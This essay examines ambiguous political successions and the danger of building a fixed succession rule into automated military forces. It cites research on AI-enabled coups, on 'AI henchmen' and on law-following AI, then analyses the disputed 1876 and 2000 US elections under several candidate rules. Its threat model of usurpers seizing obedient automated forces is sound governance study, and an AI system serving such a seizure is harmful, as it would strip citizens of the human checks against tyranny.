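# Successions with no clear lawful winner, and the danger of building a fixed succession rule into automated forces

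## What makes a succession ambiguous, and why would anyone hard-code the rule?

A political succession is the passage of a public office from one holder to the next. In most constitutional states, an election, a deadline and an official document settle who takes over, and soldiers and police keep taking orders from the office under its new holder. Occasionally two people claim the office at once. Soldiers and police must then choose to obey one of them or stay neutral, which means protecting people and public buildings while obeying neither claimant.

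Human forces can wait until a crisis comes to decide whom to obey. Officers follow the news, ring colleagues in other units and wait to see what the courts do. An automated security force (military or police systems that act on orders without needing the cooperation of human soldiers or officers) leaves less room to wait, because its designers have to decide beforehand whose commands the machines will accept. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups at the research organisation Forethought, made this point in episode 46 of the podcast *AXRP* (2025). He argued that a country that automates its whole military will have built in some answer about whom the machines support in a constitutional crisis, whether or not anyone chose that answer on purpose. His example was California trying to secede illegally with the approval of most of the United States.

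A hard-coded succession rule specifies in advance whose orders an automated force must obey, and nobody can override it when it applies. Such a rule looks easy to write when everybody can see who won. But the United States has twice had a presidential election with no clear winner, and it settled those disputes through a political bargain in 1877 and a court ruling in 2000, not by simply applying a rule fixed in advance.

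### Disputed and ambiguous successions

A succession is merely disputed, rather than ambiguous, when someone contests it even though the facts and the law settle it. Ghiotto (2024), in *(Un)lawful Orders*, imagines a president who challenges an election result in several courts and loses in all of them because no judge finds any evidence for the claims. The president refuses to leave, claims to be the true President, and invokes the Insurrection Act, which allows the use of troops at home, against the political opponent. The soldiers may be frightened or may sympathise with the president, but they can find out who is entitled to the office.

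A succession is genuinely ambiguous when informed people acting in good faith cannot agree who lawfully holds office, because the facts or the law do not settle it. Good faith matters because a usurper has every reason to manufacture doubt, so a loud dispute is poor evidence that the answer is unclear. If people who wanted the other result concede anyway, or courts with different sympathies keep reaching the same conclusion, the answer is probably clear.

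Ambiguity can come from the count. Officials determine the declared result through a canvass, in which they add up and check local returns. They misread some ballots and mislay others. If the lead is smaller than their likely mistakes, a second count may be as likely to reverse the result as to confirm it. In Florida in 2000, the certified lead was 537 votes out of nearly six million.

The law can also leave the question open or contradict itself. When President William Henry Harrison died in 1841, the Constitution did not make clear whether Vice President John Tyler became president or only exercised a president's powers. Tyler took the oath and insisted on the title, and his claim prevailed.

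Sometimes two officials each have a fair claim to certify the winner, as in 1876, when rival authorities in several states sent Congress conflicting electoral votes.

A court ruling settles a disputed succession only among people who accept that the court has the final say, and not everyone does. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) notes that American departmentalist theories reject the supremacy of the judiciary in interpreting the law.

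These sources of ambiguity tend to occur together. A gap in the law can go unnoticed for decades because landslides make it irrelevant, until a close election gives both parties a reason to have their lawyers look for it.

O'Keefe and colleagues distinguish law that is "hard" to discern from law that is "genuinely indeterminate", though legal philosophers have long argued over whether the second kind exists. The distinction matters less in practice than in theory for a force that must obey somebody at noon on inauguration day, because a question that scholars could settle with five years of research is, at that moment, about as open as one with no answer.

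Soldiers get little help from their oath when the succession is disputed. American service members swear to support and defend the Constitution, and enlisted members also swear to obey the president's orders (*What will the military do if Trump gives unconstitutional orders?*, *Los Angeles Times* opinion article, 2024). The promise to obey the president presupposes that everyone knows who the president is. Dehn (2022), in *The Good Officer*, considers a president who ignores the constitutional duties of the office and finds "little to guide his or her military subordinates". Those subordinates would have no more guidance if two people had plausible claims to the presidency.

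### Hart's core and margin

In a 1958 debate with the American Lon Fuller in the *Harvard Law Review*, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic reason to doubt that careful drafting can close every gap. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly excludes cars, but it is much less clear whether it excludes bicycles or roller skates. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, summarizes Hart as claiming that rules have a core of clear applications surrounded by a "penumbra", or margin, of uncertainty.

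Even carefully written rules leave this margin. Hart's chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* starts from the fact that no large society can run on separate directions to each individual. Law has to refer to classes of people, acts and things, and it works only because people can recognise particular acts and things as members of those classes. Legislators must choose the general words before the particular cases turn up.

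The instruction "obey the person whom the governor certifies" is clear when one governor signs one certificate on the appointed day. It is unclear when two politicians each claim to be governor, when a governor signs and then withdraws the signature, or when a certificate arrives a day late because a judge ordered a new count. A drafter can make the rule clear in more cases by writing "the governor in office on election day", but "in office" is itself ambiguous in years when the governorship is also in dispute.

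Fuller thought that Hart had conceded too little. He asked about a truck in perfect working order that some citizens want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. Schauer stresses that this example attacks the core of the rule, because Fuller would have agreed that some cases are unclear, but he denied that words by themselves make any case clear.

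A certificate can raise the same problem as Fuller's truck. Suppose the right official signs the right document on the right day, but with a gun to his head. The instruction's wording makes this a clear case, yet the certificate is worthless for the instruction's purpose. A defender of Hart could answer that other legal rules cover this, since a threat of violence can void a legal act. That seems correct, but it means the short instruction was never the whole rule. Whoever programs the machine must either include the law of duress, forgery and bribery, or accept that the machine will obey the gunman's candidate.

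So a fixed rule may give no answer in marginal cases, and in core cases it may give a definite answer that nearly everyone who knew the facts would reject. Judges and officers deal with both problems by exercising judgment, which a hard-coded rule is meant to remove.

### Why automation makes a fixed rule attractive

Despite these difficulties, someone might want to hard-code a succession because automation removes the people on whom the present safeguard against usurpers depends.

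An aspiring dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues call this dependence on a "diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce" a significant safeguard against tyranny. When South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, for example, several commanders refused orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says their refusal probably prevented something worse.

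Conscience is only part of why human troops can check a usurper. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, described a military coup as a contest over expectations. Soldiers do not want to fight each other, so each wants to be on the side the others will join. Plotters therefore capture radio stations, announce that they have already won, and rely on nobody contradicting them in time. A small part of an army can prevail even if most of the rest preferred the old government, because those soldiers never learn that they are the majority. Human troops are thus an uneven safeguard, since they sometimes stop a usurper and sometimes follow one who has bluffed well.

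Still, a usurper who has to bluff can fail, and commanding obedient machines would make bluffing much less necessary. The number of people whose consent matters is already falling. *Small Wars Journal* mentions a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one person could control 110 drones 97 percent of the time, and a Chinese announcement of one soldier controlling 200. *War Room* (2024), a US Army War College publication, points out that authoritarian governments have a particular motive to go further, because autonomous systems reduce their dependence on soldiers who may one day challenge them. Elected leaders could also end up with unconditionally obedient forces without breaking any law. On AXRP, Davidson suggested that current US law might well permit military robots that simply follow the commander in chief's instructions.

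An automated force with no built-in succession rule is still not neutral, because its machines will respond to somebody, most likely whoever controls the command system at the time. *Pathways to collapse* lists a contested succession among the moments when a faction that controls systems integral to government could use that control to its advantage.

An automated force bound to the constitutional succession would have advantages. A defeated president could not keep it by appealing to old loyalties, and a general could not win it over with a false radio announcement. If the rule were public, everyone would know in advance which claimant the machines would follow, removing the uncertainty that Singh's plotters exploit. Such a force is close to ideal in a merely disputed succession, such as Ghiotto's, because it stops obeying the loser when the term ends and there is nobody to threaten or persuade.

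When human officers refuse orders, they block people who have plainly lost. They can also delay action when nobody has plainly won, because officers who are unsure can stall, ask questions or stay in barracks. A fixed rule is a good substitute for the blocking, but it won't provide the delay unless its drafters think to include it.

### Law-following AI and the question of override

Instead of relying on a fixed rule, automated forces could replace the soldier who says no with AI agents designed to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them. O'Keefe and colleagues call such agents "law-following AI". They are loyal to the person they work for, but only within the law. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast them with "AI henchmen", which will break the law whenever that serves their principal and looks safe.

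*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) illustrates the difference between human and AI forces with a president who orders a special forces team to assassinate a rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed, a risk that AI henchmen would not face. The paper suggests that Congress fund government AI agents only if they first pass a test of lawfulness.

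O'Keefe and colleagues propose agents that are "law following in general", without hard-coding the law. Earlier scholars often assumed that a law-abiding machine would need a small set of legal commands translated into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues reject that assumption because AI systems can now read statutes and judgments in ordinary language. They do not insist on perfect obedience to every law. They care most about the core of constitutional and criminal law, and they are open to letting an agent act when it is not certain that the act is legal.

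Succession is an awkward case for law-following AI. Most of the orders such an AI should refuse are wrong in their content, like the assassination. But an order to guard a bridge is lawful if it comes from the president and unlawful if it comes from an impostor, so the AI has to know who is president before it can apply the law. When the succession is ambiguous, that means deciding how to read unclear law. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) treats it as far from obvious what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis when different authorities disagree about what is legal. In one of its scenarios, a military rushes robots into service after training them to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first.

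How much to fix in advance remains an open research question. In May 2026, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter published a research agenda, *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*. Its national security questions include how far it would be desirable to hard-code into military AI legal or ethical constraints that commanders cannot easily override, and how anyone could be confident that an adversary would not exploit those constraints.

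Both questions are especially important for a succession rule. If commanders can override it, a usurper needs only to win over the commanders, much as in an ordinary coup. If nobody can override it, the outcome depends on the document or event that triggers the rule, and a rival has a strong incentive to forge, seize or delay it. The agenda also raises the question of when friction from human decision-making is essential to liberty. A contested succession is a strong candidate, since delay can give officials time to establish the facts.

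### A sample rule

A plausible hard-coded rule for a presidential system might run as follows:

1. Obey the sitting president until noon on inauguration day, and from that moment obey the person whom the official certificate names as the winner.
2. If no certificate names a winner by noon, obey the next official in the legal line of succession until one does.
3. If two certificates name different people, obey the person whom the highest court recognises.
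4. While a succession is under way, accept no order from anyone to ignore or change lines 1 to 3.

The certificate and the noon deadline are triggers, the official acts, documents or dates on which a succession rule depends. Line 2 is a default rule, which applies when the main test gives no answer. Here the default is an acting president, though a drafter could have chosen a draw by lot. Line 3 appoints a referee. Line 4 makes the rule hard-coded. Without it, the other three lines would be standing orders that the next commander could cancel.

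The four lines deliberately leave out votes, because a machine can check the signature on a document far more easily than it can check an election. The rule in effect relies on the officials who sign. Hart's margin remains, but it now lies in the words "official certificate", "next official" and "recognises".

No publicly known military or police force works this way today. When Forethought looked at this in April 2025, military AI systems were still designed only to follow instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping them within the law. According to Forethought's later list of policy ideas, autonomous weapons in the United States are governed only by a Defense Department directive that the government could rescind at any time, and no regulation specifically covers general-purpose AI in the military. Some of the hardware already exists. The US military uses highly automated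 missile defences, and Duncan reports in *Killer robots are on the horizon* that companies are pitching armed robots to it.

Written limits on AI may not cover military use. Anthropic's published "constitution" for its Claude AI models grants Claude a right to refuse, which it compares to that of a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) observes that the document does not govern the version deployed to the military, which was constrained by contract terms instead. A November 2026 proposal, *Law at the Speed of AI*, is closer to a machine-enforced limit. Its "legal interlock" would block any engagement outside the mission plan, and a log would record who authorised the engagement and under which instrument. A succession rule would also have to test whether that person still holds the office.

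Suppose a country did give its automated force the four lines above, and then had an election like those of 1876 or 2000. Three things could go wrong:

- Would the force deadlock, because the rule names nobody, names two people, or waits for an act that never comes?
- Would the rule cause lock-in, the enforcement of a result that nobody can any longer correct by refusal, reversal or amendment? *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises a broader form of this worry, that perfect enforcement by AI agents could obstruct efforts to reform the law.
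- Would it close off a negotiated settlement, an agreement between rival claimants or their parties about who governs and on what terms, if both sides knew that at noon the machines would obey one of them whatever the two had agreed?

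## Who won in 1876, and what would each possible rule have decided?

The electoral college chooses the American president. Each state appoints as many electors as it has senators and representatives combined. To win, a candidate needs the votes of a majority of all the electors appointed. If nobody has a majority, the House of Representatives chooses the president, with each state's delegation casting one vote.

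In 1876 there were 369 electors, so a majority was 185. Samuel Tilden, the Democratic governor of New York, had 184 undisputed votes, and Rutherford Hayes, the Republican governor of Ohio, had 165. Both parties claimed the remaining 20: four from Florida, eight from Louisiana, seven from South Carolina and one of Oregon's three. Tilden needed one of these votes to win, and Hayes needed all 20.

Each of the four states sent Congress rival sets of electoral votes. *The Hayes-Tilden Disputed Presidential Election of 1876* (Haworth, 1906) reconstructs what happened from more than 20,000 pages of congressional debates and testimony, much of which Haworth considered untrustworthy. The book carries the racial assumptions of its time. Haworth also thought Hayes deserved to win, so he is most convincing when he reports misconduct by Hayes's own party, which he often does.

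### The canvass in three Southern states

After the Civil War, constitutional amendments ended slavery and gave Black men the vote. Most of them voted Republican, and in 1876 Republicans still governed Florida, Louisiana and South Carolina. White Democrats tried to win these states partly by frightening Black men away from the polls. But Republicans controlled the state boards that canvassed the returns, and all three boards claimed the power to throw out votes.

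Florida's board had two Republican officials and one Democrat. State law required them to leave out any return so "irregular, false, or fraudulent" that they could not determine the true vote. They rejected several precincts and all of Manatee County, which put Hayes's electors ahead by 924 votes. Their reasons were mostly procedural. In Key West, for example, they rejected a precinct with 401 Democratic votes and 59 Republican ones because the local inspectors had finished counting the next day, in another place. Yet they accepted a Republican return from Alachua County despite proof that someone had added 219 names to the list of voters and 219 votes to the Republican majority.

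The return from Baker County looked proper but was dishonest. The county clerk, a Democrat, had counted the votes without the county judge, although the law required both. The judge and the sheriff then met one evening in the clerk's office, with a justice of the peace whom the governor had commissioned for the occasion. They left out two precincts with Democratic majorities and signed the only return that seemed to be in legal form. Before the board rejected any votes, Hayes led the state by 45 with that return, while Tilden led by 93 with one that included every Baker precinct. The board eventually counted all of Baker's votes and reached a Republican majority by rejecting votes in other counties.

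Florida kept recounting after the electors had voted on 6 December, the date set by law for every state. The state supreme court ordered the board to recanvass the vote for governor, and the Democrat George Drew won. The board's two Republicans also recalculated the presidential vote and gave Hayes a lead of about 211 out of roughly 48,600 votes cast for him and Tilden. In January a new legislature created a new, all-Democratic board, which gave Tilden a lead of about 90.

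Florida officials also issued three certificates. Marcellus Stearns, the Republican governor until January, certified Hayes's electors. The Democratic attorney general certified Tilden's electors without clear authority, and Drew certified them again after taking over as governor.

Democrats had also pressured Black voters before the election. Some threatened them with death, but economic threats were more common, because most Black Floridians depended on white Democrats for work or land. In one county, Democrats resolved to charge people who voted for "high taxes" 25 percent more and to refuse to rehire one in three of their workers who had voted that way. Employers also handed out numbered ballots so they could check how each man voted. The board did not reject votes on grounds of intimidation because it thought it lacked the power to do so.

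Louisiana was more violent. White rifle clubs rode through some parishes (Louisiana's counties) at night, whipping Black Republicans and murdering some. On the Saturday before the election, a group of men killed Henry Pinkston and a baby in Ouachita parish and left Eliza Pinkston for dead. She had to be carried in on a chair to testify. Haworth thought she had embellished some details but that nobody had discredited the core of her account.

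Tilden's weakest elector in Louisiana received about 83,000 votes and Hayes's strongest about 76,000. The state's returning board then rejected 13,213 Democratic votes and 2,415 Republican ones, which put even the weakest Hayes elector ahead by 3,437. The law allowed the board to reject votes where violence or fraud had materially affected the result, so it had real grounds to act in places like Ouachita. But it did not follow its own rules. All four members were Republicans, and they refused to fill a vacant fifth seat even though the law required the board to represent all parties. Most of the protests it relied on had arrived too late or in the wrong form. Republican managers had opened sealed returns and inserted new protests.

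The board's president, J. Madison Wells, may have been willing to take a bribe. An intermediary who had received a letter from him helped offer the Democrats a favourable decision for $1 million, which they declined. No court could correct the board's work, because the state supreme court had held a few months earlier that no law allowed judges to review it.

Governor William Kellogg, a Republican, certified Hayes's electors in Louisiana, including himself. John McEnery, who claimed to have won the governorship in 1872, certified Tilden's. The Republicans later feared that their papers were not in proper form and prepared a new set. Two of the eight electors were too far away to sign in time, so somebody forged their signatures.

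South Carolina had as much fraud as the other two states, but its result is easier to determine. In Edgefield County, where Democrats had stuffed ballot boxes and intimidated voters, officials reported 2,252 more votes than the county had adult men a year earlier. At a schoolhouse in Barnwell County, Republicans produced 1,317 ballots, all for their own party and about four times the precinct's 1874 vote. At Ellenton, white men surrounded about a hundred Black men in a swamp before federal troops reached them, and killings of Black people in the area continued for several days afterwards.

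Even so, Hayes led by about 800 votes in the original South Carolina returns, without the schoolhouse ballots. The Republican board threw out Edgefield and Laurens counties, which increased his lead, and adjourned before the state supreme court could stop it. The court fined and jailed the board's members, and a federal judge released them. Democratic congressmen who later examined the returns also found a Hayes majority of 831. Governor Daniel Chamberlain certified Hayes's electors. Tilden's electors met and voted without certification from any governor.

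### The postmaster in Oregon

Everyone agreed that Hayes's three electors had won the vote in Oregon, each by at least 1,049 votes. But one of them, John Watts, was the postmaster of a small village and earned about $268 a year from the job. The Constitution forbids states to appoint as an elector anyone who holds "an Office of Trust or Profit under the United States".

Oregon law let the other electors fill a vacancy caused by death, refusal to act, absence "or otherwise". The Democratic governor, La Fayette Grover, argued that there was no vacancy to fill, because Watts was ineligible and had never become an elector. He held that the votes for Watts were void and that the place belonged to the Democrat E. A. Cronin, who had the next highest total. Haworth thinks this plainly contradicted the state's definition of a vacancy.

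On 6 December, Oregon's secretary of state handed Cronin an envelope containing the governor's certificates, which named Cronin and two Republicans, W. H. Odell and J. C. Cartwright. Cronin refused to give the Republicans their copies. Watts, who had already resigned as postmaster, now resigned as an elector too. Odell and Cartwright accepted his resignation and then appointed him to fill the vacancy. Cronin declared that Odell and Cartwright had left two vacancies by refusing to act with him. He filled one with a man who was waiting outside the door, and the two of them appointed another man to the second. Watts, Odell and Cartwright cast three votes for Hayes, while Cronin's group cast two for Hayes and one for Tilden.

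The Democrats' national chairman, Abram Hewitt, had explained in a November telegram to Grover that this would "force Congress to go behind the certificate". If Republicans insisted that a governor's certificate was final, Tilden would win by one vote. If they looked behind the certificate in Oregon, Democrats could demand that they do the same in Florida and Louisiana.

### The votes that nobody cast

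In principle, an honest official could have recounted the ballots in Florida and Louisiana. But a recount could not have included Black men who stayed home out of fear, or corrected the votes of those whose employers forced them to vote Democratic.

Haworth tried to estimate how Louisiana would have voted in a free election. In 41 parishes with relatively little intimidation, Black registered voters outnumbered white ones by 15,965, and the Republicans had a majority of 6,353. In 17 parishes where Republicans alleged terror, Black registered voters outnumbered white ones by 6,949, but the Democrats had a majority of 10,153. He applied the pattern of the calmer parishes to the others and calculated that Hayes would have carried the state by 8,000 to 10,000 votes.

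The estimate has several weaknesses. Republican officials had padded the registers, which listed almost 8,000 more Black voters than the 1880 census found Black men of voting age. Haworth also assumes that voters in the two groups of parishes would otherwise have behaved alike. As a check, he replaced the votes of the five most heavily intimidated parishes with their 1874 votes, and Hayes's lead fell to about 800. But 1874 was also a violent year, and that September an armed white organisation fought a battle in New Orleans and briefly drove out the governor.

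Republican tactics make the figures even harder to interpret. The party received 1,688 votes in East Feliciana parish in 1874, but in 1876 there was only one Republican ballot, and it was defective. Terror was the main cause, but the party's managers had also given up on the parish and apparently told their supporters not to vote, so that the returning board would have grounds to reject its returns. Nobody can now tell how many men were too frightened to vote and how many stayed away on instructions.

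The returning board's powers may have encouraged the violence. The board could discard votes, but it could not add those that people would have cast in safety. Haworth concluded that Democrats had therefore concentrated their violence in a few parishes with large Republican majorities. Democrats would gain a parish if the board accepted its returns, and Republicans would lose their usual majority there even if the board rejected them. Democrats denied having such a plan, though the pattern of the returns fits it well.

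Haworth believed that an honest count in Florida would probably have given Tilden a small majority, but that a free election would have given the state to Hayes. Francis Barlow, a Republican general who watched the Florida canvass, thought that Tilden had won by between 30 and 55 votes, based on the evidence he had seen. Haworth's view of a free election seems plausible, since even mild intimidation could have changed the result in a contest that close. But the same reasoning would call other states' results into question. Haworth thought that Mississippi, and perhaps Alabama and North Carolina, would also have voted for Hayes in a free election, and Congress included those states' votes in Tilden's total of 184.

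### The Electoral Commission

Under the Constitution, the president of the Senate opens the states' certificates in front of both houses, "and the votes shall then be counted". It does not specify who counts them or who chooses between two certificates from the same state. In the winter of 1876–77, Republicans controlled the Senate and Democrats controlled the House, so whoever had those powers was likely to decide the presidency.

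Committees from the two houses agreed to hand the dispute to a special commission. One early plan was to put the names of six Supreme Court justices into a hat and remove one at random. Tilden reportedly objected, "I may lose the Presidency, but I will not raffle for it." The committees dropped the lottery, and President Ulysses Grant signed the Electoral Commission Act on 29 January 1877.

The Commission had 15 members: five senators, five representatives and five justices. Five of the members of Congress were Republicans (three senators and two representatives) and five were Democrats. The Act in effect named two justices from each side and left those four to choose the fifth. Everyone expected them to choose David Davis of Illinois. Many regarded him as independent, but Senator George Edmunds, a Republican, considered him a Democrat in disguise, while the Democratic congressman William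 Springer insisted that he had never been a Democrat.

While the Act was passing through Congress, the Illinois legislature elected Davis to the United States Senate, and he declined to serve on the Commission. All the justices left to choose from were Republicans. The four justices already on the Commission chose Joseph Bradley, which gave the Republicans a majority of one. The Commission split eight to seven on every important question.

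*Objections at the Electoral Count*, a chapter of Hinds' Precedents, the official compilation of House precedents, records the majority's reasons. In the Florida case, the majority refused to hear outside evidence that the state board had certified the wrong electors. It also disregarded everything Florida's courts, legislature and new governor had done after the electors voted. It treated Louisiana the same way and held that Congress had no authority to try such questions. For South Carolina, it held that Congress, when counting electoral votes, could not inquire into how the people had voted.

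In Oregon, however, the majority looked behind the governor's certificate. It relied on the secretary of state's canvass, which showed that Watts had won, and ruled that Grover had no authority to certify Cronin instead. Watts's job at the post office no longer mattered, because he had resigned as both postmaster and elector before his fellow electors reappointed him.

Critics accused the majority of deferring to governors only when they were Republicans. Haworth replied that the majority had followed one principle in all four states: Congress must accept the canvass that state law provides for, but it may check a governor's certification of the result, because certifying is a duty under federal law. The principle is coherent and explains most of the rulings, though Haworth conceded that the majority had stretched its position furthest in Oregon. But the principle probably persuaded no one,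 since all eight members who accepted it were Republicans and all seven who rejected it were Democrats.

Under the Act, each of the Commission's decisions stood unless both houses voted to overturn it. The House rejected all four decisions, but the Senate upheld them, so they stood. Congress declared Hayes elected by 185 electoral votes to 184 on 2 March 1877, after his allies had reached a bargain with some Southern Democrats.

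### Five rules and their results

Congress could have settled the dispute by other rules, and the table applies five of them to the 20 disputed votes. The first two use only certificates and canvasses that officials had completed by 6 December, when the electors voted. Each total starts from Tilden's 184 undisputed votes and Hayes's 165.

| Rule | Florida (4) | Louisiana (8) | South Carolina (7) | Oregon (1) | Tilden–Hayes | President |
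|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Certificate of the governor in office | Hayes | Hayes | Hayes | Tilden | 185–184 | Tilden |
| (b) Official state canvass | Hayes | Hayes | Hayes | Hayes | 184–185 | Hayes |
| (c) Votes as first returned, with all of Baker County | Tilden | Tilden | Hayes | Hayes | 196–173 | Tilden |
| (c) Votes as first returned, with the judge's Baker return | Hayes | Tilden | Hayes | Hayes | 192–177 | Tilden |
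| (d) President of the Senate decides alone | Hayes | Hayes | Hayes | Hayes | 184–185 | Hayes, almost certainly |
| (e) Either house may reject votes, but 185 are still needed | None | None | None | None | 184–165 | House chooses, very probably Tilden |
| (e) Either house may reject votes, and only 175 are needed | None | None | None | None | 184–165 | Tilden, unless the Senate rejects some of his votes |

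Rules (a) and (b) give the same result in every state except Oregon, where they differ because one elector had a job in a village post office. That difference alone changes which candidate becomes president.

Rule (a) depends on who the governor is, and in Louisiana two men claimed the office. Kellogg had the stronger claim, since the federal government and the state's own courts and legislature had recognised him. If McEnery had been the lawful governor, Tilden would have won by 193 to 176. Rule (b) needs a deadline. If it had none and used each state's latest canvass, the Democratic board that met in Florida in January would have changed the winner by moving four votes to Tilden, who would have won by 188 to 181.

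Rule (c) avoids the boards' partisan decisions and gives Tilden the presidency whichever Baker return one uses. But it counts the returns from parishes where armed men had prevented a free vote. It would also have counted Edgefield's impossible total, although Hayes carried South Carolina even with that total included.

Rule (d) would have left the choice to Thomas Ferry, the Republican who presided over the Senate. Haworth had little doubt that Ferry would have accepted the Republican returns. Ferry let it be known that he "would shirk no responsibility", which makes the prediction reasonable but not certain. An officer with that power might also decide which papers Congress got to see. When a congressman produced a copy of a rival return from Vermont, Ferry replied that he had received only one return from the state, and Congress never sent the case to the Commission.

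Rule (e) was a real rule that had recently lapsed. Congress adopted the Twenty-second Joint Rule in 1865 and used it for the counts of 1865, 1869 and 1873. As quoted in the R Street Institute's *Congress’s Role in Presidential Elections*, it provided that "no vote objected to shall be counted" unless both houses agreed. Either house could therefore throw out a state's votes on its own. In 1873 Arkansas lost its votes because the Senate voted 28 to 24 not to count them, although the House voted 103 to 26 to count them. Georgia lost three votes for Horace Greeley, who had died before the electors met, because the House would not count them, although the Senate would.

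Senator Oliver Morton called the rule "the most dangerous contrivance to the peace of the nation" that Congress had ever invented. Morton, a Republican, began pressing for a different procedure while his party still controlled both houses, so his objection was not merely tactical. In January 1876, after Democrats had won the House, Morton moved not to renew the rule, and the Senate agreed. Some Democrats later argued that it was still in force. Most Democratic senators rejected that view, and Hinds' Precedents records that the minority of a House committee did too.

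The House voted on the same questions in 1877, which is good evidence of how it would have used the old rule. It voted against counting all 20 disputed votes for Hayes and one Hayes vote each from Pennsylvania, Vermont and Wisconsin. Congress still counted those last three, because the 1877 Act required both houses to agree before rejecting a vote from a state with only one return. Under the old rule, Hayes would have lost all 23 votes and finished with 162.

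The result would then have depended on whether rejected votes came off "the whole number of Electors appointed", of which a candidate needs a majority. The rule did not settle this question, which the Congressional Research Service's *Electoral Vote Counts in Congress* raises. If the votes did not come off, the total would have stayed at 369 and Tilden would have been one vote short. The House would then have chosen the president, very probably Tilden, and the Senate would have chosen the vice president, probably Hayes's running mate, William Wheeler. If the 20 votes did come off, the total would have fallen to 349 and the majority to 175, so Tilden would have won with 184. He would still have won if the three extra votes had also been removed, which would have lowered the total to 346 and the majority to 174.

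Both calculations assume that the Senate would have left Tilden's votes alone. If the 20 disputed votes came off the total and the House rejected nothing else, the Senate could have rejected 20 of Tilden's votes and elected Hayes by 165 to 164. It had possible grounds, since one of its committees was already investigating whether officials or others had denied citizens the vote in Alabama, Georgia and Mississippi, all of which Tilden had won. The House could have retaliated by rejecting votes from more of Hayes's states. If the total stayed at 369, the Senate would have gained nothing by rejecting Tilden's votes, because Hayes could not have reached the required majority of 185 without the disputed votes.

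A lawyer could have defended each of these rules before anyone knew whom it would help. Federal law already required governors to certify their states' electors, which supports (a). The Constitution lets state legislatures decide how their states appoint electors, and in 1873 a Senate committee under Morton concluded that Congress could not recount a state's votes, which supports (b). Rule (c) follows the common view that officials should add up votes and leave fraud to the courts, much as Florida's supreme court ruled in December 1876.

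Even rule (d), the most partisan of the five in practice, had a respectable source in the jurist James Kent, who had presumed decades earlier that the president of the Senate "counts the votes, and determines the result". The Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 93* notes that Kent gave no reason for this and meant it to apply only where Congress had not legislated, which was arguably the case in 1876, after the joint rule lapsed. But Haworth found no earlier president of the Senate who had claimed the power to count or reject votes. Rule (e) had governed the three most recent counts.

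A drafter choosing a succession rule in 1875 would have had at least five reasonable options. An automated force built around the governors' certificates would have obeyed Tilden in March 1877, and one built around the state canvasses would have obeyed Hayes. Consulting experts once the crisis had begun would not have settled the choice, because their opinions had shifted by then. Three of the Democrats on the Commission, Senators Allen Thurman and Thomas Bayard and Representative Josiah Abbott, had previously argued that Congress could not look behind a state's decision. All three voted to do so in 1877, when it was Tilden's only hope.

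## Did the Florida count of 2000 have a right answer?

In the presidential election of 7 November 2000, neither Vice President Al Gore, the Democrat, nor Governor George W. Bush of Texas, the Republican, could win the electoral college without Florida's 25 votes. Gore won about 540,000 more votes than Bush nationwide. Neither side alleged fraud, and nobody disputed who governed Florida, so the state's 2000 count is a simpler test than its 1876 count of whether a very close count has a right answer.

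### Thirty-six days

On 8 November, state officials reported 2,909,135 votes for Bush and 2,907,351 for Gore, a lead of 1,784. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Bush v. Gore* (2000), the margin was so small that Florida law required a machine recount, which reduced Bush's lead but did not erase it. Gore then asked for hand recounts in Volusia, Palm Beach, Broward and Miami-Dade, four mostly Democratic counties with a combined 1.8 million ballots.

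The counties had until 14 November to file their returns, which left little time to count by hand. Katherine Harris, Florida's secretary of state, refused to waive the deadline. Under one section of the election code, she "shall" ignore late returns, and under the next, she "may". The Florida Supreme Court resolved the conflict by moving the deadline to 26 November. According to CBS News' *Excerpts From Court Ruling*, the judges recalled their court's comment from 25 years earlier that the will of the people mattered, not "a hyper-technical reliance" on statutes. The U.S. Supreme Court set this decision aside because it could not tell what grounds the judges had relied on. On 11 December, the Florida court reinstated the 26 November deadline, which had already passed.

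On 26 November the state's canvassing commission certified Bush as the winner by 537 votes. Its total included hand recounts from Volusia and Broward, but not from Palm Beach, which missed the new deadline, or Miami-Dade, which had recounted only some of its ballots.

Gore contested the result the next day and lost before a trial judge. On 8 December the Florida Supreme Court partly reversed that judge by four votes to three (Florida Supreme Court, *Decision Announcement by Clerk*, 2000). It ordered a hand count of about 9,000 Miami-Dade ballots on which machines had found no vote for president, and of similar ballots in every county that had not already checked them by hand. It also awarded Gore 168 more votes from Miami-Dade and 215 from Palm Beach, though Bush maintained that the Palm Beach figure should be 176. Those additions alone would have cut Bush's lead to 154 votes, or to 193 using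 his Palm Beach figure.

Counting began on 9 December, and the U.S. Supreme Court stopped it the same day by five votes to four. In a dissent from the stay order, *George W. Bush et al. v. Albert Gore, Jr. et al* (2000), Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by three other justices, objected to halting "the counting of legal votes". The Court heard argument on 11 December and ruled for Bush on 12 December. Gore conceded on 13 December, 36 days after the election.

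### What seven justices agreed on and what five decided

Much of the dispute concerned punch cards. The voter pushes a stylus through the card beside a candidate's name to knock out a small piece of cardboard called a chad. Sometimes the chad stays attached by a corner or two, or the stylus leaves only a dent, called a "dimple". An undervote is a ballot on which the machine finds no choice for president, and an overvote is a ballot on which it finds more than one. Neither goes into the machine total.

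The Florida Supreme Court told counters to accept a ballot if it gave a "clear indication of the intent of the voter". The U.S. Supreme Court's unsigned majority opinion called this unobjectionable as a starting point, but found no rules to make counters apply it uniformly. Palm Beach County first rejected chads that were still fully attached, switched to accepting any that let light through, switched back, and then used no fixed test until a judge ordered it to consider dimpled chads. Broward County used a more generous standard and found almost three times as many new votes as Palm Beach, far more than the difference in population could explain. In Miami-Dade County, a witness had seen three members of the same board apply different standards.

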